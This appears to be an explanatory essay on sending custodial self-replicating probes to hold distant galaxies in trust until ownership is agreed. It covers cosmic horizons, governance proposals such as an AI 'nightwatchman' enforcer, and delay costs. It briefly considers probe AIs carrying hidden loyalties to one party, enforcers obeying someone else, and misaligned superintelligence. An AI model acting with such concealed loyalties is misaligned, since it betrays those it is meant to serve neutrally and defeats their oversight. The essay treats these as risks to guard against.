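# Settling space in trust before deciding who owns it

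## What it means to hold space in trust

Holding space in trust means sending uncrewed probes to distant stars and galaxies to occupy and protect them, while leaving open who will own them. Nobody can do this today. The idea belongs to a small literature by philosophers, physicists and others who think about humanity's very long future. They start from the observation that almost all the matter and energy people could ever use lies beyond the Solar System. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, estimates in its guide *Space governance* that fewer than five people research the governance of space with that long future in mind.

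Some galaxies will pass out of reach before people agree on who should own them, and one group may seize others before then. Under the proposal, a custodian could keep these galaxies available until there is agreement, provided that it stays neutral and the builder of the probes does not become the owner in practice.

### Why distant galaxies pass out of reach

Distant galaxies are moving away from the Milky Way, and the farther ones are moving faster. Davis (2025), in *The Expanding Universe*, gives the rule as v = HD, where v is the speed of recession, H is the expansion rate, and D is the distance. The space between the galaxies is stretching and carries them apart like marks on a rubber band. In the late 1990s astronomers discovered that the expansion is accelerating, and they call whatever causes the acceleration "dark energy".

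Acceleration puts a limit on travel. Suppose that a light signal leaves Earth today for a remote galaxy. It covers a light-year every year, but the remaining distance keeps stretching, so each light-year it covers is a smaller share of the journey. Cosmologists describe the stretching with a scale factor, a(t), which is the size of space at time t relative to its size today. On a map that shows every galaxy at its present distance, the farthest the signal can ever get is

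D = c ∫ dt / a(t), summed from today into the infinite future,

where c is the speed of light. The philosopher Toby Ord works through the consequences in *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021). In the standard model of cosmology, lengths will eventually double every 12 billion years. In each such period the signal crosses half as much of the map as in the period before, and a series of halves has a finite total, here about 17 billion light-years. Ord's fuller calculation, which allows for the slightly faster expansion rate of the present, gives 16.5 billion.

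The event horizon is the distance beyond which no signal sent today will ever reach a galaxy. No probe can outrun light, so the same limit applies to probes. The reachable region is the set of galaxies that something launched today at a given speed could ever reach, and it is smaller for slower craft. A probe that maintains half the speed of light gets half as far as light does, and so reaches an eighth of the volume.

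A galaxy stays visible after it crosses the horizon, because telescopes go on collecting light that left it billions of years ago. Ord estimates that people could still affect fewer than 5% of the galaxies now visible, and that about three of the roughly 20 billion galaxies still in reach pass out of reach each year.

Gravity holds nearby galaxies together despite the expansion of the universe. Ord compares them to two weights on a rubber sheet, joined by a spring strong enough to keep them the same distance apart however far the sheet stretches. The Milky Way and Andromeda are the two large members of the Local Group, a gravitationally bound cluster of about 55 galaxies. Andromeda is about 2.4 million light-years away and approaching at about 120 kilometres a second, according to *The Future of the Local Large Scale Structure* (2007). Astronomers agree that the expansion will not pull Andromeda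 away, but disagree about whether it will collide with the Milky Way. *Apocalypse When?* (2024) puts the chance of a merger within 10 billion years at close to 50%, while the main model in *The Fate of the Milky Way-Andromeda System* (2026) puts it at 90%.

The region gravitationally bound to the Milky Way does not extend even to the Virgo cluster, only some 50 million light-years away. *Future Evolution of Structure in an Accelerating Universe* calculates that the cluster's mass is too small by a factor of 100 to hold the Milky Way. In simulations by Nagamine and Loeb (*Future Evolution of Nearby Large-Scale Structure*), every galaxy not bound to the Local Group eventually leaves the event horizon. The expansion therefore sets a deadline for reaching Virgo and everything beyond it, but not for reaching Andromeda, which is in the Local Group.

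The deadline is well supported but not certain, because these results assume that the acceleration continues. Recent maps from the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), a galaxy survey, have raised doubts about whether dark energy is constant. Bamonti (2026), in *Does DESI Provide Evidence for Dynamical Dark Energy?*, argues that the data favour a changing dark energy within one common way of describing it, but do not establish a new physical ingredient. Ahmad, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Does DESI point towards transient cosmic acceleration?*, have fitted a model in which today's acceleration is temporary. In such a universe the sum above would have no limit, and a signal could reach any galaxy given enough time. The evidence that the acceleration has already stopped looks weak. *Present Day Cosmic Acceleration from SDSS and DESI BAO* (2026) attributes it to a shortage of measurements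 at small distances.

### How one probe could fill a galaxy

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from materials it finds. 80,000 Hours compares it to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that drops more acorns. The probe would arrive at a star, mine an asteroid or a small planet, and build solar collectors and a factory to make more probes for the neighbouring stars. If the number of probes doubles with each round, 37 rounds give more than 130 billion, enough for every star in a galaxy of 100 billion. Most of the time needed to spread through the galaxy would be spent travelling. At a tenth of the speed of light, a probe needs about a million years to cross a galaxy 100,000 light-years wide.

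By the same logic, one successful arrival per galaxy is enough. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation that already spans stars could launch a project to settle the whole reachable universe relatively easily. Their calculation concerns energy and materials, and nobody has built even a crude version of the spacecraft required. Ord points out that the craft would have to survive for millions of years between galaxies and still be able to slow down at the end.

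Most of this literature concerns settlement by probes that carry the plans for a society or perhaps digital minds. A custodial probe would only occupy a region and guard it under rules set before launch, which an authorised body could later amend.

### Title, possession, custody and control

Suppose a grandmother leaves a house to a six-year-old. A trustee looks after it until the child grows up, and rents it to a tenant. The child, the trustee and the tenant have different rights over the house, and the same distinctions apply to a galaxy.

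| Term | Meaning | The house | The galaxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | The recognised right to own a thing and decide its use | The child | Nobody yet |
| Possession | Physically having it | The tenant | The probes on site |
| Custody | Holding and protecting it, with no right to consume it, sell it or decide its final use | The trustee | The probes, if they keep to their rules |
| De facto control | The practical power to decide what happens to it | The trustee, within limits that a court enforces | Whoever can actually direct the probes |

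(Lawyers in the English tradition would say that the trustee has "legal title" and the child the benefit. Title here means the fuller right, which the trustee lacks.)

Escrow is a closer match in one respect, because the property has a holder before it is settled who will own it. The buyer of a house pays a deposit to an agent, who passes it to the seller if the sale goes through and returns it if the sale fails. The agent holds the money for some weeks. The galaxies would be held for much longer, and some of their beneficiaries, the people the custodian holds them for, have not been born.

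Escrow works because the agent has little to gain by stealing the deposit and a nearby court can make him return it, but a probe in another galaxy has no court nearby. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that neighbouring galaxies might take millions of years to learn of an offence and prepare a response. It proposes putting an AI enforcer in every colony, strong enough that no inhabitant could overpower it. The colonists would own and govern their star, but the enforcer would have the final say on whatever its code covers. It would have control without title, and if it malfunctioned or obeyed someone else, the colonists' title would be worth little to them.

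### Three ways to proceed

Humanity could let anyone who can launch spacecraft do so. This needs no agreement, and in practice whoever arrived first would become the owner. Forethought warns that a free-for-all might reward groups for burning resources to accelerate more probes closer to the speed of light, though it is unsure how much they would waste. *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a forum essay, classes a race to the stars as a failure of civilisation that leads to conflict and squandered resources. A race would also be hard to undo, since nobody can easily recall self-replicating craft.

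A second course is to ban launches until the parties have settled ownership. A ban keeps every option open, except for the galaxies that recede out of reach in the meantime. It works only if everyone able to launch complies, and 80,000 Hours doubts that serious delay is always feasible, because companies and states have strong motives to go ahead. *How to make the future better* raises the possibility of partial versions, such as temporary norms or "if… then" agreements that take effect once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's.

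The remaining option is to launch probes now and hold whatever they reach in trust, and several writers have proposed versions of this. It makes sense only if a galaxy keeps its value while it waits. Stars burn in the meantime, but Ord notes that they will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as starlight. If later technology could extract energy from a reasonable fraction of the rest, for example by dropping matter into black holes, leaving the stars alone would preserve nearly all of the galaxy's value. If starlight turns out to be the only usable energy source, waiting loses much more of that value.

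### Two reasons to launch early

One reason to launch early is that distant galaxies are receding out of reach. This reason applies equally to everyone, and it is weak over any period that matters to politics. Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really". He estimates that a year's delay is worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster, or the venture more likely to succeed, by one part in five billion.

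The other reason is to forestall a rival. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) studied two groups of the same species racing for the universe, each able to see what the other is doing, and found that the group with more resources shuts the other out completely. According to a comment on the forum post *To reduce astronomical waste*, rivalry makes people hurry even when waiting would bring better craft, because whoever launches first takes the space around everyone else and may then block later probes from passing through. A group might also launch early and count on copying its competitors' research afterwards.

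This second reason applies to Andromeda as well as the far galaxies, and it could matter within decades. In the model behind *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, a small head start in building solar collectors around the Sun leaves the first mover with about five times its competitor's energy after some 36 years. One commenter objected that no faction with the technology would wait while another pulled ahead, so large gaps might never open. That is a good reason to doubt the fivefold gap, but the factions would still be racing if each started as soon as it could.

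If the only concern were galaxies receding out of reach, people could agree first, launch afterwards and lose almost nothing. The case for custody therefore depends heavily on the risk that a rival will launch first, and on the suspicion that a ban on launches would fail. This is awkward for supporters of custody, because a launch meant to forestall a rival looks much like a seizure to that rival.

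### Bloc A and Bloc B

A simplified case illustrates the difficulty. Only Bloc A can build and launch the probes, and Bloc B can only consent or object. Both sincerely want a fair division later, but they have not agreed whether that means shares by population, equal shares for each bloc, or something else. Bloc A proposes to send probes to every reachable galaxy at once, use none of the galaxies, and let a joint body divide them in a century.

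Bloc B is being asked to give up its objection now in return for how machines designed by Bloc A will behave. Even if it trusts Bloc A's present leaders completely, it may worry about their successors in ninety years. Bloc B has good reason to accept only if the arrangement meets four conditions.

1. Neutral builders. Whoever designs, constructs and launches the probes must be unable to turn that role into a larger share. Forethought would not currently trust any government with the surveillance powers that its own enforcer needs, and Bloc B has at least as much cause to be wary of Bloc A.
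2. Neutral probes. The machines must follow the declared rules and no others. The danger is a hidden loyalty, a concealed disposition in an AI system to serve one party against those rules. An ordinary bug could do similar damage, and if all the probes share one design they share the bug.
3. Genuine later instructions. When the joint body reaches its decision, the message must arrive, the probes must be able to tell it from a forgery, and they must carry it out. Bloc A must not be able to send a valid order alone. Since the expansion limits messages as it limits probes, there must also be a default rule, which settles what a probe does if no valid instruction ever comes.
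4. Restraint on site. The probes may use what they need to survive and stand guard, and must leave the rest alone. This is harder than it sounds, because a probe that can keep a rival out of a galaxy needs mines, energy and probably weapons, and with the same equipment it could keep out the rightful owners.

A failure in any one of these can be enough to defeat Bloc B's claim. Honest builders may still launch a flawed machine, and a sound machine doesn't help Bloc B if only Bloc A holds the codes. How much assurance Bloc B should demand is partly a matter of judgement, but Forethought would probably oppose its own, narrower scheme without strong guarantees that the enforcer would apply only its limited code.

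## Published proposals for holding or reserving space before dividing it

Bloc A's version of custody, which sends probes first and leaves ownership open, combines ideas from several related proposals. Forethought suggests putting an AI enforcer on every probe. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has suggested distributing the universe in instalments over centuries. The philosopher William MacAskill suggests that any rules for space should have expiry dates, and Toby Ord suggests that humanity spend centuries thinking before it spreads to the stars. None of them proposes sending machines ahead to hold galaxies for owners who have not yet been chosen, and most lean towards keeping probes at home for longer. Someone may have argued for the whole combination elsewhere, since much of this debate takes place in blog posts and their comments.

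These proposals are untested arguments and scenarios. Reasoning of this kind can expose a hidden requirement or a contradiction, for instance that nobody can correct a code of law that nobody can tamper with. It cannot show that engineers could build the machine a proposal relies on, or that rival states would agree to it. Bloc B also cannot use it to work out how often such a machine would break its rules.

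### An enforcer in every colony

Forethought calls its enforcer a nightwatchman, after the philosopher Robert Nozick's name for a state that only enforces contracts, protects property and defends its people. A government can do this on Earth because its officers can reach an offender. Kevin Kohler, whom Forethought cites, points out that empires have held together with communication delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. The delay between galaxies is millions of years, so Forethought wants the law to travel with the settlers.

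The enforcer would be an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. For example, a group settling a star in Andromeda would take one with them, and under its code they must respect other people's property, must not endanger the universe and must not create suffering on an astronomical scale. The rule against endangering the universe covers dangers such as vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle in its path. Forethought cites one writer's estimate of about 25% that a technologically mature civilisation could set this off on purpose, which is a judgement about unsettled physics.

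As the settlers mine and build, the enforcer watches their industry grow, because a large enough factory could produce weapons to overpower it. If they design a superintelligence, the enforcer makes sure that the new system either shares its aims or lacks the means to interfere. When the settlers later want to send a probe to the next star, the enforcer allows it only if the probe carries a copy of the enforcer and obeys any rules against racing. Each new colony therefore starts with an enforcer it is too weak to remove, and the enforcer keeps that advantage for as long as it runs.

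Settlers could also use the enforcer to make bargains. Someone on Earth might agree to spend resources on a cause that someone in Andromeda cares about, in return for the same favour. If the partner in Andromeda cheated, Earth would not find out for more than two million years, and would have kept its side of the bargain all that time. Enforcers at both ends could hold each party to the deal. More tentatively, Forethought suggests that enforcers might collect taxes for public goods such as research.

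The code can change. If everyone votes for a new prohibition, every enforcer should adopt it, and the same channel could carry warnings about newly discovered dangers. Forethought expects few such warnings because scientists will probably have worked out the main physical risks before expansion begins. It doesn't specify who votes or how, or explain how an enforcer would tell a genuine vote from a forgery. It also acknowledges that the most distant settlements will eventually stop receiving messages.

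The enforcers could be temporary. Once settlers have reached every star system they can, and the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, a disaster in one galaxy could no longer spread to the next, so the machines could switch themselves off. Forethought thinks that the great majority of lives may come after that point, in which case few people would ever live under an enforcer. The drawback is that nobody would then stop a cruel regime inside its own galaxy.

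Without the settlers, the machine in this scheme would be close to a custodial probe. But Forethought's enforcer protects property that somebody has already divided, whereas custody begins before the division. Forethought is also in less of a hurry, and accepts that its requirement might delay launches until people have reflected on the code, and perhaps until technology is nearly mature, so that the designers know which dangers to guard against.

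Forethought calls it imprudent to send probes first and enforcers later, because a rogue star system might outrun or overpower an enforcer that arrives late. It exempts probes that are very slow or cannot replicate themselves. A custodial probe does replicate itself, so the warning applies to it, and it would have to carry all its restraints at launch. Even if the ownership of a galaxy is left undecided, what the probe may do there would have to be settled before it leaves.

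One reader of Forethought's essay suggested that, to learn more before anyone leaves, governments could raise everyone's resources tenfold, see what goes wrong and then do it again, rather than give each person a share of the universe at once. About seven more steps would bring people to a full share of the Sun's output, and any mistakes would still be close enough to correct. An enforcer might also be tested close to home first. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes setting one up on Earth, as the centrepiece of a US-China treaty to avoid a race to superintelligence. Its scenario assumes that developers have more or less worked out how to train an AI they can trust, and Bloc B would need proof that they had.

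### Shares of the universe, released over centuries

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, is a detailed scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It covers space settlement in an epilogue and a supplement on space governance. Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved this material out of the main text because they feared that discussing galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington.

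Under the plan, everyone would receive a claim on space. A comment on *AI 2040* puts each person's share at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, or two galaxies each by Ord's count of 20 billion galaxies. According to a critical post, *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality*, owners could sell their claims, perhaps after a waiting period, and one version sets aside 10% of all resources for people who have behaved altruistically. The supplement also raises the possibility of releasing the universe in instalments, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on.

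The instalments bring this plan closer to custody than anything in Forethought's essay. After a hundred years, the first two releases would still leave 80% of the universe undivided, and somebody would have to stop the owners of the first 20% from taking the rest. Forethought quotes a passage from the supplement, the source of its own proposal, about putting an enforcer on every probe to stop colonies from seizing space that belongs to others. That rule would have to cover undivided galaxies too, since they belong to nobody yet. Such a galaxy would sit empty, protected by restrictions on everyone's craft, whereas under custody a custodian would already be there. Leaving the galaxy empty avoids putting an armed machine there, but a single launch that evades the restrictions could be enough to lose it.

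*Contra AI 2040* proposes a variant in which people divide everything within 1,000 light-years now and each further shell of 1,000 light-years later, through a contest or civic process yet to be designed. Since the Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years wide, dividing it alone would take dozens of rounds. This would let people correct the faults of one round before the next. One commenter predicted that people would collect more shares by cloning themselves or raising many offspring loyal to them, perhaps in secret. The post's author replied that the rules could count all the clones of one person as a single claimant, and that forcing loyalty on other offspring could violate the universal rights in the scenario's epilogue. Either rule would be hard to enforce if people acted in secret.

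### Rules that expire

In *How to make the future better*, MacAskill mainly wants to avoid making permanent decisions too early. The Sun gives out about a billion times as much energy as reaches Earth, so a country that captured a large part of it could turn a brief technological lead into permanent superiority without going to war. He suggests any new space treaty or law could include a clause that makes travel beyond the Solar System, or any claim to resources there, conditional on international agreement. Few space negotiators expect rapid expansion within 10 to 30 years, so he thinks the clause could pass without much resistance.

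*How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?* (2019) proposes that the space economy should use no more than an eighth of the Solar System. It argues for setting the limit far in advance because people will find it much easier to agree on one now than after competing interests have formed around shrinking opportunities.

MacAskill also wants major new laws and institutions to lapse unless people renew them, perhaps after 20 years. If AI squeezes decades of change into a short time, they could expire after a set amount of computation instead. Thomas Jefferson similarly told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years and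 brought those into force four years after that. He credits the temporary terms with helping bring in countries other than the United States.

Intelsat is useful evidence because it is a real case that resembles Bloc B's position. A weaker party joined a project led by a stronger one, partly because it knew the terms would be renegotiated. But the members could renegotiate because they were all on the same planet. New terms would take effect on a probe in another galaxy only if it obeyed the message to adopt them.

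Expiry also works differently in space, because the end of a launch ban starts a race, whereas an ordinary law lapses with the rest of the legal system still in place. If a custodian's mandate lapsed with nothing to replace it, either the galaxy would be unguarded or an armed machine would have no instructions. A temporary mandate for probes would therefore need a default rule that Bloc B could accept forever, which makes calling it temporary much less reassuring.

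Even so, a long ban may be harder to sustain. Scott Alexander notes on Astral Codex Ten that the START and New START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades between them, and that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. He expects that a deal between the United States and China on AI would probably collapse if the parties did nothing with it for fifty years. A centuries-long ban on launches would have to hold far longer than any of these. Custody would not depend on rivals waiting that long, because the probes would already have left, but the probes would outlive the treaty meant to govern them.

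### The long reflection

Ord proposes the most ambitious version of waiting. In *The Precipice* (2020), he proposes that humanity first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long period working out what is worth doing, and only then begin to fulfil its potential. Stocker, in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, quotes the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, which places this period of reflection before any irreversible choice, such as whether to spread to the stars. Ord speaks of a period lasting centuries or more. The institute suggests tens of thousands of years, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million.

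The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, objects mainly to the power needed to prevent irreversible change for that long, which would be close to that of a world government. Goldstein and Salib (2026) make a similar objection in *Liberalism Forever*. They calculate that at 3% annual growth, the world economy would be about 360 times its present size after 200 years. Growth on that scale would transform society, so anyone who wanted 200 years to prepare for the change would have to prevent it in the meantime. Goldstein and Salib ask whether that would mean banning both AI development and space settlement.

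One commenter in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* replies that the dispute is really about values. According to this commenter, Hanson would accept that reflection makes a future that is good by present standards more likely, but he has little interest in steering the future by those standards. That may explain why the benefits do not persuade him, but it leaves the objection about power unanswered. Someone who cares a great deal about present values still has to say who would enforce the pause and what would stop the enforcers from keeping their power afterwards.

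Goldstein and Salib consider two milder versions of the long reflection. In the first, liberal societies may already be in one, since elections and markets constantly revise people's ideas about what is valuable, but then it is unclear what the proposal adds. In the second, a superintelligence could do the equivalent of millions of years of human thinking in an hour. People would then have to either obey its conclusions or treat them as advice, and Goldstein and Salib doubt that many people would accept advice very different from what they already believe.

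Custody could let people reflect without stopping growth at home, because the journeys take so long. A probe that left for Andromeda today at half the speed of light would take nearly five million years to get there, and a message sent at any time in the first two million years would arrive before it. People could therefore debate while the probes travelled, for longer than any of the reflections that Ord and others have in mind. Hanson's objection would still apply to the galaxies, though, since the custodians would have to keep out everyone who had finished reflecting and wanted to move in.

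### Lock-in and surveillance

Forethought admits that its scheme is a lock-in event, meaning that later generations might be unable to undo it. If the code is too broad or too hard to amend, it could shut out moral and social progress. If it is too narrow or too easy to amend, rogue colonists will find a gap in the wording or rewrite it. A fault in the enforcer would be just as hard to undo if every colony had the same design. Forethought defends the scheme on the grounds that the alternatives it considers, such as having a very wise AI make all the important decisions in each star system, would lock in much more.

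Goldstein and Salib doubt that people in liberal societies would agree to anything so permanent. People can already bind themselves for long or short periods through contracts, elections and legislation, and Goldstein and Salib see no clear reason to prefer a bargain that AI has made very strong and very long. There is a reason to prefer one between galaxies, because a contract depends on a court that can reach both parties. Their doubt carries more weight on Earth, where the joint body that amends the custodians' rules can remain an ordinary institution whose members voters or governments can replace, even if the probes are built to last.

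Owners can cause lock-in as well. In the discussion of *AI 2040*, one commenter objected to giving large parts of the universe to people with fanatical beliefs, religious or secular. Another replied that the scenario forbids slavery and torture, and that few groups of settlers would keep the same dogma for more than a couple of thousand years. That reply depends on beliefs continuing to drift as they always have. Someone also pointed out that believers could tell an obedient AI to keep them faithful. Custody would only postpone this problem, because the joint body would face it as soon as it began to give galaxies away.

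Forethought is also concerned about surveillance. An enforcer might have to monitor every large industrial site in a star system to catch people building superweapons or unauthorised spacecraft, and Forethought concedes that some views of freedom and privacy rule this out. It hopes to limit the intrusion by focusing the monitoring on the most serious harms.

The objection is much weaker in an empty galaxy because there is nobody to watch. It applies again once the beneficiaries move in and have to live beside an armed guard. The rules would therefore have to specify when the guard leaves, and the new owners would need some way to confirm that it had gone.

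### Early claims and present wealth

*Contra AI 2040* argues that permanent claims would make today's inequality much worse. A thousand galaxies contain roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so if people live as long as their energy lasts, someone with a thousand galaxies could live about a thousand times as long as someone with one. The post compares the plan to Russia after the Soviet Union, when ordinary citizens received shares in state companies and largely sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few people controlled the companies. It adds that people who expect the division to reflect their wealth will rush to get rich beforehand and will resist safety measures that slow them down.

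Its remedy is to bar people, for a thousand years, from selling their shares, leasing them or pledging them as collateral. Most legal systems already forbid people to sell themselves into slavery or to sell their organs. One commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that many people would sell if allowed, because there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority to part with a share of the universe. The Russian experience suggests otherwise, although those citizens were selling factories in an economic crisis, and nobody knows how people would value a galaxy they could never visit.

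Goldstein and Salib are not very worried about early claims, even under what MacAskill calls "seizers keepers", where whoever grabs a resource first keeps it. They argue that trade moves property to the people who value it most, whoever had it first. Rockefeller and Carnegie began with enormous leads in oil and steel, but neither of their companies dominates the world market now. If an owner hoards a resource, others invent a substitute, and if a firm grows too powerful, a democracy can break it up, as the American government did with Standard Oil. They argue that common ownership weakens the incentive to put resources to use, and that splitting resources into very small shares makes deals slow and costly.

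This is a serious argument for property on Earth and perhaps within the Solar System, but it gets weaker with distance. Standard Oil was subject to a government, and its customers and rivals were close by. The owner of a galaxy millions of light-years away would be subject to no government and have no need to sell anything, and it is hard to see what could substitute for matter and energy. Under "seizers keepers", the first owner would also be whoever built the fastest probes, which is the outcome Bloc B is trying to avoid.

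Holding space in trust delays its allocation, so nobody has a claim to hoard or sell in the meantime. But people may still compete for shares early. If they expect the joint body to divide up galaxies in a century, they can start trading promises about their future shares on the day the probes leave, unless the rules forbid it.

### Property after superintelligence

All these schemes assume that ownership will still mean something once machines are much more capable than people. Simon Lermen's essay *On Owning Galaxies* argues that it probably won't, because human survival depends on many specific conditions that a superintelligence could destroy in pursuit of many different goals. Lermen thinks that people who debate how to share out galaxies wrongly treat human extinction as a stranger outcome than the survival of property rights.

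A reply to *On Owning Galaxies* accepts much of this but distinguishes three possibilities. If the AI has goals that conflict with ours, nobody gets anything. If it cares about what is morally good, it might redistribute all wealth, although the commenter notes that companies are not currently trying to build such a system. The third possibility is an AI that follows its specification, the document in which a company sets out how it should behave, in the spirit the company intended. Property might well survive in that case, which the commenter thinks is worth planning for as one scenario among several.

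Custody is useful mainly in the last of these worlds, because the first has no beneficiaries left and the AI in the second would share without a trustee. But an AI that faithfully follows its specification is only as neutral as the company that wrote it. If that company belongs to Bloc A, the probes could obey perfectly and still give Bloc B no protection.

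## What waiting costs, and which galaxies a later decision can still reach

During a century of negotiation, the expansion of the universe would carry about 300 of roughly 20 billion reachable galaxies permanently out of reach. Expansion also limits how long Bloc A and Bloc B can take to decide, because their instruction has to cross the same expanding space as the probes. Neither effect is large over political timescales. Expansion is a much bigger obstacle to hearing back from the probes and to following them.

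### How fast the reachable region shrinks

The sum that gives the event horizon starts at the moment the light leaves. For light that leaves at time t, the horizon is at

D(t) = c ∫ dt′ / a(t′), summed from t into the infinite future.

Cosmologists call this distance comoving, because they measure it on the map of present positions, which does not grow as space stretches. If the light leaves a year later, the sum loses its first year, in which the light would have covered c/a(t) of the map. So the horizon changes at the rate

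dD/dt = −c / a(t).

Since a(t) is 1 today, the horizon shrinks by one light-year a year. In 10 billion years, when space has stretched to almost twice its present size, it will shrink by about half a light-year a year.

The radius of the region reachable today, R, is 16.5 billion light-years on Ord's figures. Gott, Jurić and colleagues did the same calculation with older measurements in *A Map of the Universe* and got 4,740 megaparsecs, or 15.5 billion light-years. Both calculations assume that dark energy is constant. A sphere of the smaller radius holds nearly a fifth fewer galaxies.

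The number of reachable galaxies is proportional to R³, where R is the radius of the reachable sphere, 16.5 billion light-years. Each year the sphere loses a layer one light-year thick, which removes a fraction 3/R of the galaxies, or about 2 in every 10 billion. This gives Ord's figure of three galaxies a year. He rounds his count of reachable galaxies up from 17.5 billion to 20 billion because the data are uncertain, and the rounding alone equals some 800 million years of losses. Three a year is also an average, since the galaxies in a cluster cross the horizon more or less together.

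### What a delay costs

| Delay before launch | Share of reachable galaxies lost | Galaxies lost, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 55 million | 300 |
| 1,000 years | 1 in 5.5 million | 3,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,500 | 3 million |
| 100 million years | 1 in 55 | 300 million |

Only much longer delays would put a large share of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Ord estimates the loss at about 20% after a billion years and 80% after 10 billion. These percentages are nearly the same for any craft faster than about 2% of the speed of light, although slower craft can reach fewer galaxies to begin with. Probes travelling at half the speed of light would lose access to one galaxy for every two or three years of delay.

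Three hundred galaxies is an enormous amount to give up for a century of talks, and anyone who reasonably feels that no negotiation is worth that loss has to give the same weight to the other 20 billion. Suppose that launching before an agreement raised the chance of one party seizing everything by one in a million, and that a seizure counted as a total loss. The expected loss from that added risk would be about 55 times the loss from waiting a century. Bloc B could hardly be confident that the added risk was smaller than one in a million.

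The galaxies at the edge of the reachable region are also the last that anyone would reach. Ord calculates that craft leaving today at the speed of light would take 30 billion years to reach half of the reachable galaxies and 100 billion to reach 99%.

Once probes reach a galaxy, leaving it idle might waste little or nothing. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković point out in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) that the energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to temperature, and that the universe is cooling. A civilisation that wanted as much computation as possible would gather its resources, wait more than a trillion years and then get up to 10³⁰ times as much computing from each unit of energy. Ord notes that other physicists have questioned this strategy, and that hardware may never work at such low temperatures. The gain would also mean little to beneficiaries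 who wanted to live under a star.

### How late an instruction can leave

Suppose that the probes leave today and keep up a constant speed v, which depends on how much energy the builder can put into them. They reach galaxies out to a distance (v/c)R on the map. The joint body takes a time T to decide and sends its decision by radio or laser. The horizon has meanwhile shrunk by about cT, so the signal gets no farther than R − cT. It reaches every galaxy the probes hold as long as

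T < (1 − v/c) × R/c,

where R/c is 16.5 billion years. That leaves a window of about 165 million years for probes at 0.99c, 16.5 million years at 0.999c and 16,500 years at 0.999999c. For delays of billions of years the formula is too strict, because the horizon shrinks more slowly as space stretches. At half the speed of light it gives 8.25 billion years, and the full sum gives nearly 12 billion.

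If probes travel at the speed of light, a later decision can never reach any of the galaxies saved by launching early. Launching now instead of after a delay T saves the galaxies between R − cT and R, but a decision sent after the same delay reaches only as far as R − cT. Probes slightly slower than light have nearly the same problem. If they travelled at 0.999999c and the debate lasted a million years, the decision would miss about 98% of the galaxies saved.

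This hardly matters for a negotiation of ordinary length. If the parties took a century, the probes could travel within six parts in a billion of the speed of light and still receive the result. Even the million-year reflection that MacAskill once suggested would only require the probes to travel slower than about 0.99994c.

A signal also travels faster than the probes, so even if it leaves T later, it arrives first at any galaxy farther away than T / (1/v − 1/c), where v is the probes' speed. For a century's delay and probes at 0.99c, that distance is 9,900 light-years, so the decision would reach Andromeda and every galaxy beyond it before the probes did. At 0.999999c, the distance is 100 million light-years.

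So if Bloc A's probes travelled at 0.99c, they would never hold another large galaxy for an unknown owner. They would have their orders on arrival, provided they could receive the message in flight or the sender repeated it long enough that it was still arriving when they landed. A probe that received no message would follow its default rule. Bloc B would have less reason to worry about a long guardianship and more reason to worry about whether the probes would carry out the right order once they received it.

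### Probes that coast

A craft needs fuel to keep a constant speed relative to the galaxies around it. Davis (2003), in *Fundamental Aspects of the Expansion of the Universe and Cosmic Horizons*, distinguishes this speed, called peculiar velocity, from a galaxy's recession velocity. Recession velocity can exceed the speed of light, but peculiar velocity cannot. A coasting craft's peculiar velocity falls because it keeps entering regions where the galaxies are already receding in its direction of travel. Its momentum, which is proportional to v / √(1 − v²/c²), shrinks in proportion to 1/a(t), where a(t) is the scale factor of the universe. A probe launched at 0.99c slows to 0.96c by the time the distances between galaxies have doubled, and to 0.71c by the time they have grown sevenfold, about 33 billion years from now.

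A coasting probe covers a comoving distance of v/a(t) each year, where a(t) is the scale factor and the probe's speed v keeps falling. Adding up these distances, using Ord's values for matter and dark energy, gives the probe's reach. The window for decisions lasts until the horizon shrinks to that distance.

| Launch speed | Galaxies given up by coasting | Window for a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 86% | 23 billion years |
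| 0.99c | 34% | 2.5 billion years |
| 0.999c | 13% | 780 million years |
| 0.999999c | 0.4% | 24 million years |

The change is greatest for the fastest probes, whose window grows from 16,500 years to 24 million. But the window widens only when the probes give up the galaxies that a late decision would have missed. Ord notes that coasting has a practical advantage, since a craft that has already slowed down is easier to stop. He also describes how probes could avoid most of the slowing by making many short hops and accelerating again at each one.

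### Reports and replies

The window above is for a message that travels one way. If the parties want to hear what the probes have found or done, the probe's journey out and the report's journey back both have to fit within the horizon:

d/v + d/c < R/c.

For probes close to the speed of light, d can be at most half of R, or about 8.2 billion light-years. An eighth of the galaxies they can reach are within that distance, or about 2 billion by Ord's estimate. No report will ever arrive from the rest. Slower probes do not go as far, so reports could return from a larger share of the galaxies they reach, about 30% at half the speed of light.

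A reply takes another d/c. If the joint body wanted to hear a report and then answer it, for example because the probes had found life, it could do so only within a third of R, even with probes close to the speed of light. That is one in 27 of the galaxies within R, or roughly 700 million.

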